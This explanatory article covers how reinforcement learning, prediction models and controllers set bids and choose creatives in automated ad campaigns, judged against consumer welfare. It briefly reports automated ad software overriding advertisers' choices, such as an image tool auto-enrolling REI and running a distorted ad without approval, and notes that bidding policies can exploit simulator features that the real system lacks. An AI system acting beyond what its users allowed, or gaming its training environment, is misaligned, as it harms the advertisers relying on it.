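# Reinforcement learning in advertising campaigns and the welfare of consumers

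## How does an automated ad campaign work?

Online platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and Google make their money largely by selling advertisers the chance to show ads to their users. They sell ads by the impression, which is one showing of one ad to one person. Staff at the advertiser or its agency used to choose the audience, make the ads and decide what to pay. Software now makes many of these choices by trial and feedback. It shows ads, records who clicks or buys, and shifts towards what worked.

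Reinforcement learning (RL), one way to automate an ad campaign, is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the results of its actions which ones bring the most reward over time. In advertising, the reward is based on the clicks, conversions, revenue or costs that a campaign records. A conversion is whatever the advertiser wants to happen after an ad is shown, such as a purchase or a sign-up. A higher reward does not necessarily mean that the people who see the ads are better off.

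### From the opened app to the recorded purchase

Suppose a woman opens Instagram and there is room for an ad after the third post. Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, has a moment to fill the space. Its software first gathers the ads whose advertisers have chosen an audience that includes her. Meta (2024), in an engineering post on its retrieval system Andromeda, puts the starting pool at tens of millions of ads. Andromeda cuts these to a few thousand, and larger models then rank what remains.

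For each remaining ad, the ranking models estimate how likely she is to do what the advertiser wants. Instagram calls this the estimated action rate in its help page on machine learning in ads, and explains that it may draw on her activity on and off Meta's services. Advertisers then bid, mostly through auto-bidding software that follows a budget and a goal they set. One ad wins the auction and appears on her screen.

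A person who sees an ad usually scrolls past it, but may also hide it, click on it or buy something. If they buy on the advertiser's own website, the advertiser can report the sale and its value to Meta, where an attribution rule determines which ad gets the credit. In April 2021, an Apple privacy change removed most of the device identifiers Meta had used to follow people from an ad to a purchase (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Advantage+*). Since then, Meta has had to use models to estimate the missing links between ads and purchases, so part of what a campaign records is an estimate.

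The results feed back into the system at different speeds. Bidding software adjusts its bids during the day based on how fast the budget is being spent. Meta also continuously trains its large prediction models on new data, so the system has already changed slightly by the next impression.

### Why the highest bid can lose

Instagram's help page names three things that make up an ad's "total value score": the advertiser's bid, the estimated action rate and the quality of the ad. The quality score reflects feedback from people who view or hide the ad, plus assessments of features such as sensationalised language. Two marketing firms, in Graphed's *What is Facebook Ad Bidding?* and on a page by Power Digital, write the arithmetic out:

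total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The multiplication converts a price per result into an expected value per impression. If an advertiser will pay $20 for a purchase, and one impression in 500 leads to a purchase, the advertiser is in effect offering 4 cents per impression. Quality is added to this value, so it has to be in the same unit. Here is an auction with three invented ads, with values per thousand impressions to keep the figures readable.

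| Ad | Bid per purchase | Expected purchases per 1,000 impressions | Bid × rate | Quality | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mattress | $30 | 1 | $30 | $2 | $32 |
| Phone case | $12 | 4 | $48 | $1 | $49 |
| Running shoes | $20 | 2 | $40 | $12 | $52 |

The mattress seller bids the most and comes last. The phone case would win on bid and response alone, but it loses to the shoes because of its poor quality score (suppose many people hide the ad). If every quality score were cut to a quarter, the phone case would win by $48.25 to $43. How much an unpopular ad costs its advertiser therefore depends on how much weight the platform chooses to give quality.

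In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the runner-up's bid. Bidders have no reason to bid less than the item is worth to them, because their bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay. Under the same rule, applied to the scores in the table, the shoe seller would pay $18.50 per purchase, the bid at which the shoes would tie with the phone case.

Google's auction for display ads, the banners and images on websites and apps, works similarly. It ranks ads based on bids, campaign goals and a quality score, according to Google's *About the Display Network ad auction*.

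### Where reinforcement learning comes in

*Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest* (Zhou, Loh and colleagues, 2026) describes an RL system that Pinterest, an image-discovery platform with about 619 million monthly users, has used on live campaigns. Pinterest already had a controller, a feedback rule that nudges bids up or down when a campaign drifts from its target. The RL system sets how strongly the controller reacts, once a day for each campaign.

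The state is what the learner observes each morning, including the days the campaign has left, its daily budget, its target spending curve and the previous day's revenue, cost per click and click-through rate (CTR, clicks divided by impressions). The action is what the learner does in response. It can turn each of the controller's two dials slightly down, leave it alone or turn it slightly up, which gives nine possible actions. The reward has two parts, how much of its budget the campaign spent and how little it paid per click, both measured against what the usual settings achieve. The policy is the rule for choosing an action based on the state, for instance "if few days are left and much of the money is unspent, turn the first dial up".

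A learner can find out what an action does only if somebody tries it. Trying actions with uncertain results is called exploration, and in advertising each trial spends an advertiser's money. Zhou and colleagues note that random bids on live campaigns are often unacceptable for that reason. This pushes engineers towards offline RL, which trains on logged data without acting in the live system. Pinterest's engineers allowed some exploration but kept all nine actions close to settings that had already worked well.

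Many of the hopes and fears about RL concern its ability to plan ahead. In general the learner maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is today's reward, r₁ is tomorrow's, and the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, fixes how much the future counts. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten days away counts for about a third of its face value. At γ = 0 every term but the first disappears. The learner is then a contextual bandit, the one-step form of RL, which judges each choice by its immediate reward alone.

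Pinterest runs its system with the discount factor γ set to 0, so it operates as a bandit, although the paper's title describes it as reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues chose this setting to avoid the errors that arise when a model trained on old logs also learns from its own forecasts of future reward. They use a separate weighting to handle the trade-off between one day and the next.

The difference matters to the person seeing the ads, because an ad might win a click today and leave her a little more tired of the brand next month. A bandit's objective covers only the immediate reward, whereas a planning learner's also covers later rewards. Even then, her fatigue counts only if it eventually affects clicks, sales or whatever else makes up the reward. Meta has worked on both kinds of learner. *Pearl* (2023), a paper on the company's RL software, lists a contextual bandit for choosing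 creatives (the text, image or video of an ad) among its projects, alongside RL for budget-limited bidding and for long-term value in recommendations.

### Prediction does much of the work

The estimated action rate, which strongly affects the outcome of the auction, comes from supervised learning rather than RL. Engineers give a model many past impressions with known outcomes, and training adjusts the model until its probabilities fit those outcomes. The trained model outputs a probability, such as a 0.2% chance of a purchase, but it doesn't choose actions or receive rewards as an RL agent does.

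Despite its name, Meta's central ads model, the Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM), is a prediction model. It is optimised to predict click-through and conversion rates (Meta, 2026), and its training data include ad content and records of how users interacted with both ads and ordinary posts (Meta, 2025). Meta credits GEM with 5% more ad conversions on Instagram and 3% more on Facebook's main feed in the second quarter of 2025, which are large gains by industry standards. Pinterest's bidding system, which uses RL, cut the cost per click by 0.25%. These results measure different things on different platforms, but they are a reason not to assume that RL accounts for most of an automated campaign's power.

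The bid combines the two methods. Zhou and colleagues explain that, under standard assumptions, the best bid is the predicted value of the impression times a multiplier that depends on the campaign's budget and targets. Supervised models predict the value, and a controller or an RL agent sets the multiplier. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a similar split in Meta's bidder, where the agent sets a single bid and the auction system scales it by the expected conversion rate, which the agent does not control.

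The distinction between RL and the other parts of an ad system matters for assigning blame when something goes wrong. Suppose a platform shows ads for high-interest loans mostly to people who are already in debt. This is a result of ad delivery, the platform's choice of which eligible people see an ad. Accurate predictions of who will respond, combined with an auction that rewards response, are enough to produce the pattern, so switching off every RL component might change nothing. The prediction models are not entirely separate from RL, though, because they learn from impressions that their own earlier predictions helped to select. If a low estimate keeps an ad from ever winning an auction, the ad never generates the data that could correct the estimate. The system as a whole therefore learns by trial and feedback, even where no single part is an RL algorithm.

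### What the advertiser still supplies

Meta calls its automated campaigns Advantage+. According to Rijo, "Advantage" features widen a setting that a person has chosen, while "Advantage+" features replace that person's choice. The advertiser supplies an objective, a budget, a country and a set of images, texts or videos. Software then determines who sees which version, where and at what price.

Meta's *Advantage+ Campaign Experience for Sales, App, and Leads* sets three conditions for the status, all of which a campaign must meet. The advertiser must set one budget for the whole campaign, which the software then divides among its parts. The campaign must not restrict placements, the spots in Meta's apps where ads appear. At least one part of the campaign must leave the audience open. Under this audience setting, the software treats most of what an advertiser enters about its customers as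 a suggestion, and Rijo counts only location and minimum age as hard limits in practice. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Meta tightens ad API rules, expands AI-driven targeting with new placement flexibility*, Meta introduced an option in late 2025 that lets the software spend up to 5% of a budget on placements the advertiser had excluded, if it predicts better results there.

Meta's *Bid Strategy* setting has a fully automatic option, which seeks the cheapest results with no ceiling on cost, and three others that let the advertiser add a target cost, a maximum bid or a minimum return. Meta does not guarantee that it will keep to the target cost. Advertisers who aim for reach can also control frequency, the number of times one person sees the same ad or campaign in a given period. Without such a limit, frequency depends on how many auctions for the same person the ad wins.

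The newest part of a campaign to be automated is the ad itself. In June 2026 Meta presented a tool, then in testing, that shows marketers which of their ads are performing well, generates new ones based on those results and tests them, using each round to inform the next. *Meta launches advanced AI ad features* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that selected advertisers got it first. The trade publication PPC Land (2026) gives the fullest account of the tool. It also describes a change to sales campaigns planned for that summer, in which Meta's software would use a seller's product data (title, price, availability, description) to assemble the best-performing ad for each viewer in real time. By October Meta was adding AI agents to Ads Manager, its campaign software, according to *Meta porta gli agenti AI in Ads Manager* (Engage, 2026).

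Ads sometimes run without human approval. In June, the outdoor retailer REI found that Meta had automatically enrolled it in a tool that modifies images, and that a distorted picture of a bicycle had run as its ad on Instagram for about a week.

In late 2026, an advertiser still supplies the product, money, objective, brand materials and sales data, and it can still set some limits if it looks for the options to do so. TechRadar's *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (2026) describes the role Meta intends for advertisers as managerial, centred on providing the right context. Google sells a comparable automated campaign type called Performance Max.

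### Three parties, two of whom set the reward

The advertiser wants sales, or something that leads to sales, at a cost that leaves a profit. The platform wants advertising revenue now and in later years, so it needs advertisers satisfied with their results and users who keep coming back. The consumer mostly came to look at friends' photos or find a recipe. She may be glad to learn of something worth buying, but she does not want to be misled, pressured or bored.

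The advertiser and the platform together set the campaign's objective. Meta's *Bidding overview* lists optimisation goals, including link clicks, app installs, conversions, purchase value, video views and reach, and the advertiser picks one. A company promoting an app can choose reach and pay for views by as many different people as possible, or it can choose installs, and Meta will deliver the same ad to people more likely to install the app. The list has no goal for whether buyers are still satisfied a month later. Pinterest's reward, which consists of budget spent and cost per click, doesn't include this either.

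Consumers have some influence over the ads they see. They can hide an ad, which affects its quality score, or adjust their ad preferences, and whether they click also serves as feedback. Platforms present this arrangement as good for everybody. Google's page on its display auction argues this on the ground that people see the ads most relevant to them. Relevant ads can save people time searching, and a platform that disgusts its users will lose them. But this protection depends on the platform's estimate of how much users will tolerate before leaving, and someone whose friends are all on Instagram will tolerate a lot.

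Judging whether a campaign serves people requires a standard other than the campaign's own metrics. Here, consumer welfare means what people gain from ads and the purchases they lead to, minus the money, time, attention and wellbeing they lose, judged by their informed preferences. Informed preferences are what a person would choose if she knew the relevant facts and had time to think. Relying on her own tastes limits how paternalistic the standard is. Under this standard, someone who knowingly overpays for a handbag because she loves it is not worse off. A click does not prove that a person benefited, because people click before they know what they are getting.

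Suppose two people see the same ad and buy the same blender for $60. The first would have paid $80 with full knowledge of the product, so she gains $20. The second believed the ad's false claim that the blender crushes ice. Without that feature it is worth $35 to him, so he loses $25. The campaign records each purchase as a $60 conversion and treats it as a reason to show the ad to more people like the buyer. The hundreds who saw the ad and bought nothing all count as zero, whether it amused or annoyed them.

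## How does reinforcement learning set the bids?

In a single second-price auction, the best bid is what the impression is worth to the advertiser. But a campaign with a limited budget faces thousands of auctions, and money spent on one impression cannot buy a better one later. The best bid is therefore usually below the impression's value, by an amount that depends on how much money and time remain. Engineers use reinforcement learning to work out that amount.

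### What it costs to win

In *Real-Time Bidding by Reinforcement Learning in Display Advertising*, Cai, Ren and colleagues (2017) model bidding as a decision process that later systems build on. They treat a campaign as a series of auctions. The state consists of the number of auctions left (t), the unspent budget (b) and the features of the impression on offer (x), such as the user's location, the time and the web page. The action is a bid (a) from zero to the remaining budget. The advertiser wins if the bid is at least the market price δ, the highest competing bid, and then pays δ. The reward is θ(x), the impression's predicted click-through rate, for a win and zero for a loss.

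Let V(t, b) be the number of clicks the campaign can expect from its last t auctions with budget b, if it bids as well as possible. Once the bidder knows the features of the impression on offer, the expected number becomes

V(t, b, x) = max over 0 ≤ a ≤ b of { Σ_{δ ≤ a} m(δ, x) · [θ(x) + V(t−1, b−δ)] + Σ_{δ > a} m(δ, x) · V(t−1, b) }

Here m(δ, x) is the probability that the market price is δ. The sum over δ ≤ a covers the prices at which the bid wins. The campaign then gains θ(x) expected clicks and is left with one auction fewer and δ less money. The sum over δ > a covers the prices at which the bid loses and the budget is unchanged. The maximum picks the bid with the highest total. With no auctions left, V is zero, so a program can start from the end of the campaign and work backwards. The discount factor γ is 1 because a click is worth the same whenever it comes.

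In the recursion, winning at price δ gains θ(x) clicks but gives up V(t−1, b) − V(t−1, b−δ), the clicks that the same money would have bought later. The bidder should therefore offer the highest price at which the gain is at least as large as the loss.

Suppose two auctions remain, the budget is 2, and the market price is 1 or 2 with equal chance. The impression in the last auction will have a predicted CTR of 0.02. A campaign that reaches it with a budget of 2 is sure to win, so V(1, 2) = 0.02. With a budget of 1 it wins half the time, so V(1, 1) = 0.01, and with no budget it cannot win, so V(1, 0) = 0. The table gives the expected clicks over both auctions for each possible bid in the first auction.

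| Predicted CTR now | Bid 0 | Bid 1 | Bid 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 0.0200 | **0.0225** | 0.0200 |
| 0.030 | 0.0200 | 0.0300 | **0.0350** |

The bidder should bid 1 for an impression worth 0.015 clicks, because paying 1 gives up 0.01 later clicks and paying 2 would give up 0.02. For an impression worth 0.03 clicks, it should bid the whole budget of 2. A one-step learner, which has a discount factor of 0, would bid 2 in both cases because its objective places no value on money saved for later. Some other part of the system therefore has to spread out its spending.

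Real campaigns are too large for a full table of V. Cai and colleagues estimate that a medium-sized one goes through 100,000 auctions in ten minutes. They solved smaller cases exactly and trained a neural network to estimate how many clicks one more unit of budget would bring. A neural network is a formula with many numbers that are adjusted during training. The network did not always work well for larger budgets, so they also tried splitting a long campaign into short ones, which was more reliable.

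The baseline was linear bidding, which multiplies the predicted CTR by a fixed factor. On logged auctions from two Chinese advertising companies, the RL bidder won more clicks in 46 of 50 comparisons. For the nine campaigns of one company, iPinYou, the average gain was 22% under the tightest budget and 7% under the loosest, which makes sense because planning matters most when money is short. In a live test on five campaigns over four days in July 2016, the RL bidder got 44.7% more clicks than linear bidding for the same money. That result is a poor guide to the gains RL offers today, because the test was small and linear bidding took no account of the remaining budget. Meta and Pinterest have since tested RL against carefully tuned bidding software, and their gains are fractions of a percent.

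### Why neural networks seldom bid freely

The advertiser pays for mistakes made by the platform's bidding software. Korenkevych, Cheng and colleagues (2023), describing work at Meta in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies*, warn that at some companies' scale even a slightly worse policy can lose millions of dollars within hours. They add that advertisers strongly prefer software whose behaviour somebody can explain. Zhou and colleagues make a similar case at Pinterest, arguing that a neural network might badly overspend or underspend a budget and that engineers would struggle to find out why in time.

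Training in a simulator avoids this problem because simulated mistakes lose no money, but policies that do well in simulation may do badly live. In *Sustainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Auto-bidding*, Mou, Huo and colleagues (2022) ranked ten bidding policies in a simulator and then tested all ten live at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce group. The policy ranked first in simulation came ninth in the live test, with results 2.5% below the comparison policy, and the one ranked third came last. The best policy in the live test, 4.4% above the comparison, had ranked seventh in simulation.

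Mou and colleagues give two main reasons. Alibaba's real system first does a rough screening of about a million advertisers, then runs the precise auction among the hundred or so that remain, but the simulator reproduced only the second stage. The simulator also held market prices constant, whereas real prices change with everyone's bids. A policy can therefore do well in the simulator by exploiting features that the real system lacks.

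### The controller underneath

Many platforms leave the moment-to-moment bidding to a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a type of feedback rule that engineers have long used in industry. Rawat sums it up as reacting to current, accumulated and changing errors. In advertising, the error is usually the gap between how much a campaign should have spent by now and how much it has spent. Korenkevych and colleagues give a simplified version without the derivative term:

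new bid = old bid + K_p × current gap + K_i × sum of gaps so far

Suppose a campaign has spent 40% of its budget when half of the day's impressions have passed, so the current gap is 0.10. If the gaps so far add up to 0.30, the old bid is $1.00, K_p is 0.5 and K_i is 0.1, then the new bid is 1.00 + 0.05 + 0.03, or $1.08. The proportional term responds to the present shortfall, and the integral term keeps raising the bid if the shortfall persists. A derivative term would respond to how fast the gap is changing, for example by raising the bid less when the campaign is already catching up.

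A controller of this kind takes little computation to run, and an engineer can see why it raised a bid, but somebody has to choose the K values, which engineers call gains. Strong gains may suit a two-day campaign that has to spend quickly, but could make bids swing up and down needlessly in a month-long one. Zhou and colleagues point out that no single setting suits hundreds of thousands of different campaigns. Meta and Pinterest use RL to choose the gains, a narrower task than choosing the bids.

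### Meta: train with a network, then throw it away

Meta's existing bidding rule is a formula with a couple of dozen adjustable numbers, used to make one decision per campaign per minute. Korenkevych and colleagues wanted better values for those numbers without changing the formula.

They first needed records of what happens when bids differ from the usual ones. For two weeks, on a small share of traffic, they multiplied each bid by a random factor. The factor typically changed the bid by about 5%, with a cap of 50%. This exploration noise made results about 0.5% worse, close to the most that Meta would accept. The resulting logs covered about 200,000 campaigns, each up to a week long, and 1.2 billion decisions in all.

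The team then trained offline on the logs, using an actor and a critic. The actor, which chooses the bids, was the existing formula plus a small network that set how much the bids varied during training. The critic, another neural network, estimated how much value a campaign would collect after a given bid. Training adjusted the formula's numbers to increase the critic's estimates.

Offline training has a well-known trap. The critic has little evidence about bids that rarely appear in the logs, so some of its estimates for them will be far too high, and training will steer towards exactly those bids. Conservative Q-learning counters this by adding a penalty to the critic's training:

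α × { log Σ_a exp Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a) over bids the old policy would make }

Q(s, a) is the critic's estimate for bid a in state s. The logarithm of the sum rises mainly with the highest estimates, so the penalty pushes these down. Subtracting the average cancels the push for familiar bids, which leaves unfamiliar ones with lower estimates. A larger weight α makes training more cautious. In Meta's simulator, training was unstable when α was very small, and the policy barely changed when α was 1. With α at 0.1, performance settled more than 0.5% above the old rule's.

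When training ended, Meta discarded both networks and deployed only the old formula with its new numbers. Engineers could inspect it as before, and it needed no extra computing power. In two week-long live tests of about 50 billion impressions each, the new numbers improved the main performance measure by 0.17% and 0.16%. The 95% confidence intervals excluded zero but were wide for effects this small, from 0.05% to 0.30% in one test and from 0.03% to 0.27% in the other. The live gain was about a third of the simulated one, another sign that simulators can greatly overstate gains.

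Unlike Pinterest's one-step learner, Meta's learner takes later rewards into account. Its discount factor of 0.9998 applies every minute, so a reward one day later counts for about 75% as much as an immediate one, and a reward one week later for about 13%. The possible improvement is still limited, because the method can find only policies that the old formula can express and is reliable only when the new policy stays close to the old one, as Korenkevych and colleagues acknowledge.

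### Alibaba: explore, but not too far

Mou and colleagues took a different route and let a learner experiment in the live system, within bounds. They started from a trusted policy and defined a safety zone of bids within a distance ξ of what that policy would have bid. They then proved a limit on how much value the experiment could lose:

difference in expected value ≤ ξ × L × ΔT × γ^{t₁}

L is the most that a campaign's expected value can change when one bid moves by one unit, and ΔT is the number of time steps with experimental bids. The last factor discounts losses that begin only at step t₁. If L is 2, the experiment lasts ten steps and there is no discounting, moving each bid by up to 0.5 lowers the expected value by at most 10 units. Engineers can therefore choose the largest loss they will tolerate, which Mou and colleagues set at 5%, and calculate the width of the zone from it. The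 proof assumes that a small change in a bid never causes a sudden jump in results, so the guarantee doesn't hold for campaigns where it does.

Inside the zone, the system favours bids that the policy in training rates highly, so that it learns more from each experiment. In live tests with 1,300 advertisers, this targeted exploration reduced purchases by 1.83%, compared with 3.32% for plain random noise. Both losses were within the 5% limit.

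Alibaba then alternated between collecting data and training offline. In live tests on 1,500 advertisers, four successive policies produced 3.20%, 3.41%, 3.57% and 3.75% more purchases than an earlier policy trained in a simulator. Alibaba had trained the first of the four on ordinary logs from the trusted policy, before any exploration. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on real data instead of simulated data, and the three rounds of exploration added about half a percentage point.

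Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory-wise Iterative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Auto-bidding*, offer an explanation for why such rounds add little. If a policy bids too low all day and random noise raises one bid, the campaign spends more than planned, and the policy lowers the next bid to compensate. The two changes cancel out, so the log never shows what a day of higher bids would have achieved. Li and colleagues instead change the policy's parameters once, at the start of the day, and keep them fixed until midnight. In their simulator, this produced more days with unusually good or unusually bad results, and the training then gives the good days extra weight. Their safety rule sets how far the next bid may stray, based on the day's results so far and a forecast of the rest.

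### Pinterest: nine settings, chosen every day

Pinterest's system, which Zhou and colleagues described in October 2026, also keeps its PID controller. The system chooses among nine settings, which combine changes to the proportional and integral gains. Each change is a fixed percentage (20% in the paper's example). The derivative gain stays fixed because its signal is too noisy. Once a day the system writes its choices into a table, which the controller uses to adjust bids every few seconds, so the neural network doesn't run during auctions.

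To learn what the settings do, Pinterest splits each campaign's budget and audience into two separate parts. The larger part follows the learned policy and the smaller part runs one of the nine settings at random, so advertisers are in effect paying for a permanent, mild experiment.

For each setting, the network estimates the percentage change in the share of the budget spent and in the cost per click, compared with what the standard controller would have achieved. A network trained on raw values would mostly learn to tell campaigns apart, because changing the setting might only move the cost per click from $1.00 to $1.01, a much smaller difference than that between campaigns. In offline tests, training on percentage changes raised estimated revenue on a campaign's final day by 2.77%, compared with 0.08% for training on raw values.

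A single formula combines the two estimates:

score = effect on budget use − β(d) × effect on cost per click

The weight β depends on d, the number of days left. Early in a campaign, β is high because unspent money rolls over to the next day, so the system can wait for cheap clicks. From seven days before the end, β falls steadily and spending the budget becomes more important. In an invented example, setting A raises budget use by 2% and cost per click by 1%, while setting B lowers budget use by 0.5% and cost per click by 2%. With β at 1, A scores 1.0 and B scores 1.5. With β at 0.2, A scores 1.8 and B scores −0.1. The ranking reverses although the estimates are the same, and engineers can change the balance without retraining the network. The system then picks at random among the best few settings, favouring those with higher scores.

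Choosing how β falls is as much a business decision as a technical one. Zhou and colleagues compared three schedules offline, on campaigns in their last week. An abrupt drop on the final day reduced advertisers' cost per click the most, by 1.23%, but cut Pinterest's revenue by 1.11%. A smooth S-shaped decline raised revenue by 1.41% but made clicks 0.49% more expensive. Pinterest chose a straight-line decline, which made clicks 0.34% cheaper and left revenue about the same.

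The 0.25% fall in cost per click came from a seven-day live test and was statistically significant. Clicks rose by 0.19% and revenue stayed flat. In campaigns that ended during the test, however, advertisers spent 0.43% more and got 0.25% more clicks, so they paid 0.18% more per click. If those differences are taken at face value, each additional click cost about 1.7 times the average. Some advertisers would gladly pay that to use up a budget, but others would rather have kept the money. Pinterest earns more either way, because it is paid for what the campaign spends.

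For two months after the launch, Pinterest compared the system with a holdout that kept the standard settings. Clicks were 0.98% cheaper in campaigns with at least a week to go and 0.72% cheaper in the rest. These figures look better than those from the live test, but the holdout was so small that Zhou and colleagues ran no significance test and treat the comparison as a rough guide.

Because the discount factor is zero, the planning happens outside the RL. The controller's target spending curve spreads the money over time, and a β schedule that engineers wrote by hand determines when the system stops waiting for bargains.

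### Models that learn from whole campaigns

Some Chinese platforms now set bids with generative models, the kind used in image generators and chatbots. The models learn from logs of complete campaigns what a successful sequence of bids looks like, then produce a new sequence suited to the current campaign.

A diffusion model begins with random noise and refines it step by step into a plausible campaign with the desired result. DiffBid, a model of this type, generates the path a campaign should follow and then works out which bids would keep to it. It did poorly on AuctionNet, a public benchmark from Alibaba whose score is the value a bidder wins minus a penalty for exceeding the target cost. *PRO-Bid* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 190 for DiffBid, 326 for a basic transformer and 372 for its own system. *Generative Large-Scale Pre-trained Models for Automated Ad Bidding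 Optimization* (Lei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also ranks DiffBid low and suggests that predicting an entire campaign and then inferring the bids may be too hard to learn at this scale. Both teams were promoting rival systems, so their comparisons should be treated with some caution.

At each step of a campaign, a transformer, the type of network that underlies chatbots, receives the history so far and a target for the rest of the campaign, and outputs the next bid setting. In the basic version, the target is only the value still to be won. Wu and colleagues, who built PRO-Bid for Alibaba's international business, add the remaining budget. Suppose an advertiser has $100 and wants purchases at $5 each, so the campaign starts with a target of 20 purchases. After spending $40 on five purchases, it has $60 left for the other 15, or $4 each, so bids should come down. If the target included only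 the 15 purchases, it would be the same whether $60 or $10 was left.

A model that imitates old campaigns will also copy their mistakes. PRO-Bid's training therefore draws more often on campaigns that got a lot of value for their cost. It also tries slightly different bids, uses a second prediction to estimate how the whole campaign would have ended with each, and shifts towards the more promising ones. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this prediction can be too optimistic about bids that the logs barely cover.

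In a seven-day live test against Alibaba's existing RL bidder, PRO-Bid raised total sales value by 7.07%, clicks by 9.56% and compliance with advertisers' cost limits by 6.18%. GRAD, a transformer that Lei and colleagues built for the food-delivery platform Meituan, raised click-through rate by 3.93%, sales value by 2.18% and return on investment by 10.68%, also in a seven-day live test. These gains are many times larger than Meta's or Pinterest's, but the comparison is loose because the platforms, the measures and the quality of the software being replaced differ, and neither team published confidence intervals for its live results. Keeping to a target cost remains difficult. On AuctionNet, PRO-Bid exceeded the target in 23% of test campaigns, the lowest rate among the nine methods compared.

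### Sixteen tries at the same campaign

Safin, Khirianova and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Autobidders with Group Relative Policy Optimization*, apply group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from language-model training, to bidding at Avito, a Russian company. Like Meta and Pinterest, they keep an existing controller, and their network only corrects one of the controller's gains, within fixed bounds.

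The method does away with the critic. A simulator runs the same campaign 16 times with different random corrections and counts the clicks in each run. Each run then gets a grade:

grade = (clicks in this run − average clicks) ÷ standard deviation of clicks

Suppose four runs bring 90, 100, 100 and 110 clicks. The average is 100 and the standard deviation is about 7.1, so the grades are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training makes the corrections in the 110-click run more likely and those in the 90-click run less likely, and it limits how far the policy can move in one update. Because all the runs are of one campaign, the grades don't reflect differences between rich and poor campaigns, which a critic would otherwise have to learn.

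Safin and colleagues' results are less clear than their claim that their method consistently beats the alternatives in clicks. On BAT, a benchmark from a classified-ads marketplace, the method got 7,764 clicks, compared with 7,669 for the controller it started from. On auctions from iPinYou it averaged 938 clicks against 933, a difference well within the variation between runs. On AuctionNet it improved greatly on its starting controller, but an ordinary PID controller got slightly more clicks, 19,785 against 19,678.

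In the BAT results, the GRPO bidder, rewarded only for clicks, got 8% more clicks than the PID controller but spent about twice as much. Safin and colleagues' problem statement limits cost per click, but their default reward leaves that limit out. They have not yet run a live test. Their method also requires replaying a campaign many times, which only a simulator allows, so Alibaba's experience with simulator rankings is a warning here too.

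### What each system is trained to value

The table sets out the decision problem in each system.

| System | State | Action | Reward | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Auctions and budget left, features of the impression | A bid for one impression | Predicted CTR if the ad wins | Budget |
| Meta (Korenkevych and colleagues) | Campaign data such as budget spent and opportunities passed | One bid level per minute | Value of the auctions won | Budget; limited noise while exploring |
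| Alibaba (Mou and colleagues) | Budget left, budget spent, time left | A bid level | Value of the impressions won | Budget; at most 5% lost to exploration |
| Alibaba (Li and colleagues) | Time, budget left, speed of spending | A factor that scales all bids | Value of the impressions won | Budget; a minimum level of performance |
| Pinterest (Zhou and colleagues) | Days left, budget, spending target, yesterday's results | One of nine controller settings per day | Budget use and cost per click, relative to the standard settings | Budget; small changes only |
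| PRO-Bid (Wu and colleagues) | Time left, speed of spending, distance from targets, market history | A factor that scales all bids | Expected sales value | Budget; optional cost or return target |
| GRAD (Lei and colleagues) | Budget, costs, prices, predicted conversion rates | A bid level | CTR, minus a penalty for costly clicks | Budget; optional cost or return target |
| Avito (Safin and colleagues) | Budget and time left, traffic, last bid, predicted CTR | A correction to one controller gain | Total clicks | Budget; bounded correction |

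None of the eight has a reward term for the welfare of the person who sees the ad. GRAD comes closest in name, because Lei and colleagues describe part of its reward as "user engagement". That part is log(1 + 1,000 × CTR), so it rises with clicks even when a misleading headline attracts them. Sales value is no better a measure of welfare, because it counts a purchase at its price whether or not the buyer regrets it.

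The constraints protect money, and when Mou and colleagues or Li and colleagues call a policy safe, they mean that it will not reduce advertisers' results by more than a set amount. Cai and colleagues' state includes details of the individual user, which their bidder uses only to predict clicks and prices. GRAD also receives some information about the user when it runs live. The other six states describe only the campaign, so those bidders cannot themselves take into account that someone has already seen the ad nine times. This also limits how far they could learn to exploit one person's weaknesses.

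Consumers' reactions can still affect the bids indirectly. If people tire of an ad and stop clicking, its predicted CTR falls, and so do the bids that depend on it. On Meta's platforms, people who hide an ad also lower its quality score, which counts in the auction but which the bidder does not control. A person who is annoyed but does nothing, or who clicks and is disappointed, has no such effect. The bidding problem could take these people into account, since a limit on how often each person sees an ad can be added in the same way as a limit on spending.

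## How does reinforcement learning choose and write ads and pick their audience?

Besides a bid, a campaign needs an ad and an audience. Platforms have long used bandit algorithms to choose among finished ads. More recently, they have also trained language models and image and video generators on viewers' responses. Both kinds of learning help determine who sees a campaign, sometimes in ways the advertiser did not ask for.

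### Choosing between two creatives

Thompson sampling, a bandit method from 1933, gradually shifts impressions toward the creatives that perform better. *Efficient Optimal Selection for Composited Advertising Creatives with Tree Structure* (2021) explains that the method shows each creative in proportion to the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. A platform that instead showed two creatives equally often for a month and then kept the winner would waste many impressions on the weaker one.

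Suppose creatives A and B advertise the same running shoe, and each has had 20 impressions. A got three clicks and B got one. (Real CTRs are much lower, but these keep the counts small.) For each creative, the program keeps a curve that describes how plausible every possible CTR is:

true CTR ~ Beta(1 + clicks, 1 + impressions without a click)

The beta distribution is a standard curve for unknown proportions. The added ones mean that, before any data arrive, every CTR from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. A now has Beta(4, 18) and B has Beta(2, 20). For the next impression, the program takes three steps:

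1. It draws one random value from each curve, for instance 0.14 for A and 0.08 for B.
2. It shows the creative with the higher draw, here A.
3. It adds the result, a click or no click, to that creative's counts.

The curves overlap, so with these counts B gets the higher draw 17% of the time, and A gets the other 83% of impressions. If the program shows B, A's share drops to 69% if the viewer clicks and rises to 84% if the viewer doesn't. As the counts grow, the curves narrow and the better creative ends up with nearly all the impressions.

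A creative can take an early lead by chance. If both creatives had a true CTR of 10%, a gap of at least two clicks would appear about 42% of the time after 20 impressions each. Thompson sampling can correct a misleading early lead because it keeps showing B some of the time, though at first it collects data on A about five times as fast. A program that always showed the creative with the higher CTR so far might never show B again.

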